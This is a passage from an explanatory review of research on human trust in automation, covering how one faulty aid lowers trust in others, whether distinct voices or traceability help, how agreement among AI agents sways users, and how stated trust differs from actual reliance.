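In their 2010 journal article, Keller and Rice used aids that were 100%, 85% or 75% reliable and likewise found that an unreliable aid lowered trust in a reliable one. Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016), in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?*, note that the experiment's sample was small and came from one university, and that it had only two gauges, so the faulty aid made up half the system.

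Later experiments made the faulty part a smaller share of the system. Rice and Geels used four gauges in 2010 and still found that distrust spread. Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark used eight in 2013. Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice (2013), in *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, describe the same set-up, in which one aid was 70% reliable and the other seven were perfect. For some participants the faulty aid raised false alarms, and for others it missed real failures. Both kinds of error reduced people's dependence on the seven perfect aids, but false alarms reduced it more.

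The effect also appears in more realistic tasks. Walliser, de Visser and Shaw (2016), in *Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents*, had people supervise four simulated drones whose software labelled vehicles in photographs as friendly or enemy. When one drone was inaccurate, participants rated the three perfectly accurate ones as less trustworthy. They also checked the labels more often, took longer over the photographs and made more mistakes.

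*Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022) gives more detail on an experiment of this design with 161 students. The faulty drone was right 70% of the time. Some students learned each drone's accuracy in advance and received feedback after every answer, while the rest received neither. Among students who had a faulty drone, those without this information rated all four drones about equally. Those who received it gave ratings closer to each drone's actual accuracy but performed hardly any better.

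When one device fails, people may also distrust others they know nothing about. Rice and colleagues asked 94 people to imagine a flight. In the story given to one randomly assigned group, the oxygen masks dropped by mistake. That group trusted the autopilot, flaps, landing gear and seat screens less than the group whose story had no failure. A second survey, of 120 people, found the same pattern for a rental car with a faulty fuel warning light. People who felt more negative about failing devices lost more trust, but age, income and experience with automation did not predict the loss. These situations were imagined, and some of the distrust may be sensible, since the same company maintains all the equipment on an aeroplane.

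### Can designers stop distrust from spreading?

Making components look different has not been enough to keep users' trust in them separate. In a 2018 experiment, people lost trust in drones of different colours, shapes and sizes together, just as they did with similar drones. Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022), in *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, tried giving the components different voices. They had 82 students adjust the lights in four rooms of a simulated smart home, by hand or through a voice assistant. Half the students had one assistant for the whole house, and half had a separate one for each room, with its own name and voice. All the lights worked perfectly for 12 rounds. In the next 48, the assistant failed in the living room 40% of the time and told the students when it did.

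| Average trust, from 0 to 100 | Before the failures | After the failures |
|---|---|---|
| One voice, living room | 47 | 21 |
| One voice, other three rooms | 46 | 65 |
| Four voices, living room | 45 | 24 |
| Four voices, other three rooms | 45 | 42 |

With four voices, only trust in the living room's assistant changed significantly. With one voice, trust in the other rooms rose, the opposite of what happened with the gauges and drones. Lopez and colleagues conclude that separate voices help people judge each component on its own.

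But the separate voices did not improve calibration. The other three rooms worked perfectly throughout, so ratings of 65 fit them better than ratings of 42. Lopez and colleagues consider this interpretation but prefer their own, because trust in those rooms changed although the rooms' reliability did not. Trust may also have risen with practice, which a third group whose lights never failed could have shown. Keeping one component's failure from affecting trust in the others is therefore a different goal from making trust accurate.

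In all these experiments, the aids worked independently, so a fault in one was no evidence about the others. In the refund shop, the writer depends on what the lookup component passes on. If the lookup component is faulty, a clerk should doubt the refusals that depend on it, even if the writer works perfectly. She has no such reason to doubt results that didn't use it, but she can only identify those results if the record shows which components each one depended on. Without that record, it is reasonable for her to suspect every result. Traceability can therefore help calibrate trust in a way that different voices cannot.

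### Agreement between agents

Some systems show users several agents' opinions, and people treat agreement among the agents as a sign of reliability. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams of people answered questions with advice from two AI agents. When the agents agreed, the teams changed their answers more readily and were more accurate. When the agents disagreed, the teams more often failed to use good advice.

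*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) tested panels of three and five AI advisers. People were more willing to follow a unanimous panel than the majority of a divided one, and the paper interprets some of this as pressure to conform. Disagreement in a panel did not necessarily make people's decisions more accurate. *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) likewise found that a majority could change people's opinions quickly, while a dissenting agent slowed the change and encouraged reflection.

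Agreement among agents is stronger evidence that an answer is right when the agents make their errors independently. Suppose three agents each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.8^3, or 51.2%, and all three are wrong with probability 0.2^3, or 0.8%. A unanimous answer is then right about 98% of the time. If the three are copies of one model and always make the same mistakes, they always agree, and a unanimous answer is right only 80% of the time. Users see the same three votes in both cases, so they need to know whether the agents share a model or a source.

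### Stated trust and actual reliance

Many of these studies ask people how much they trust a system, but their answers can be a poor guide to what they do. Mehrotra and colleagues describe an example from 1994 in which information about an expert system improved people's estimates of its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

*PaperTrail* (2026) tested a program that answers questions about scientific papers and shows the evidence for each claim. The 26 participants reported less trust in the language model with this display than with an ordinary one, but their reliance on its answers did not change significantly. The paper suggests that the careful display may itself have inspired confidence, and notes that time was short and several people did little editing. In the smart-home study, the number of voices also affected trust ratings but had no significant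 effect on how often people used the automation.

Reliance can also mislead as a measure of trust. A clerk who accepts every refusal may trust the system, or she may have too many cases to check each one. It therefore makes sense to record how much trust users report, which results they accept, how long they spend and which evidence they open. If they accept errors without opening the evidence, more time may help them more than a better explanation.

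### Longer use

Laboratory studies reveal little about how trust develops over months. Participants in the smart-home study used the system for less than an hour, which Lopez and colleagues describe as typical of this research. They know of only three studies of trust in several components that lasted several days, and these are among the few that found people trusting each component separately. Experienced users may therefore be less likely to let distrust of one component spread to others, but those studies also used different tasks, which could explain the result.

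People probably check more carefully in a study than they would at work. Many participants in the final Magentic-UI study carried out the task themselves in a browser to check the answer. Several said they would want something quicker in everyday life, and one said she could "shut [her] brain off when using these systems". Errors were also common in the studies. Half the answers in the Magentic-UI study were wrong, and errors affected every run in the Trace2Flow study. A user who meets one error in a hundred results has much less reason to stay alert.

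Calibration also takes longer to measure in real use when errors are rare. If one case in a hundred contains an error, a company would need about 2,000 cases to observe how a user responds to 20 errors. Planting known errors would shorten the wait, provided that someone removes them before anyone acts on the results. But if planted errors are too frequent, users will learn to expect them, and the test will no longer measure how they normally work.
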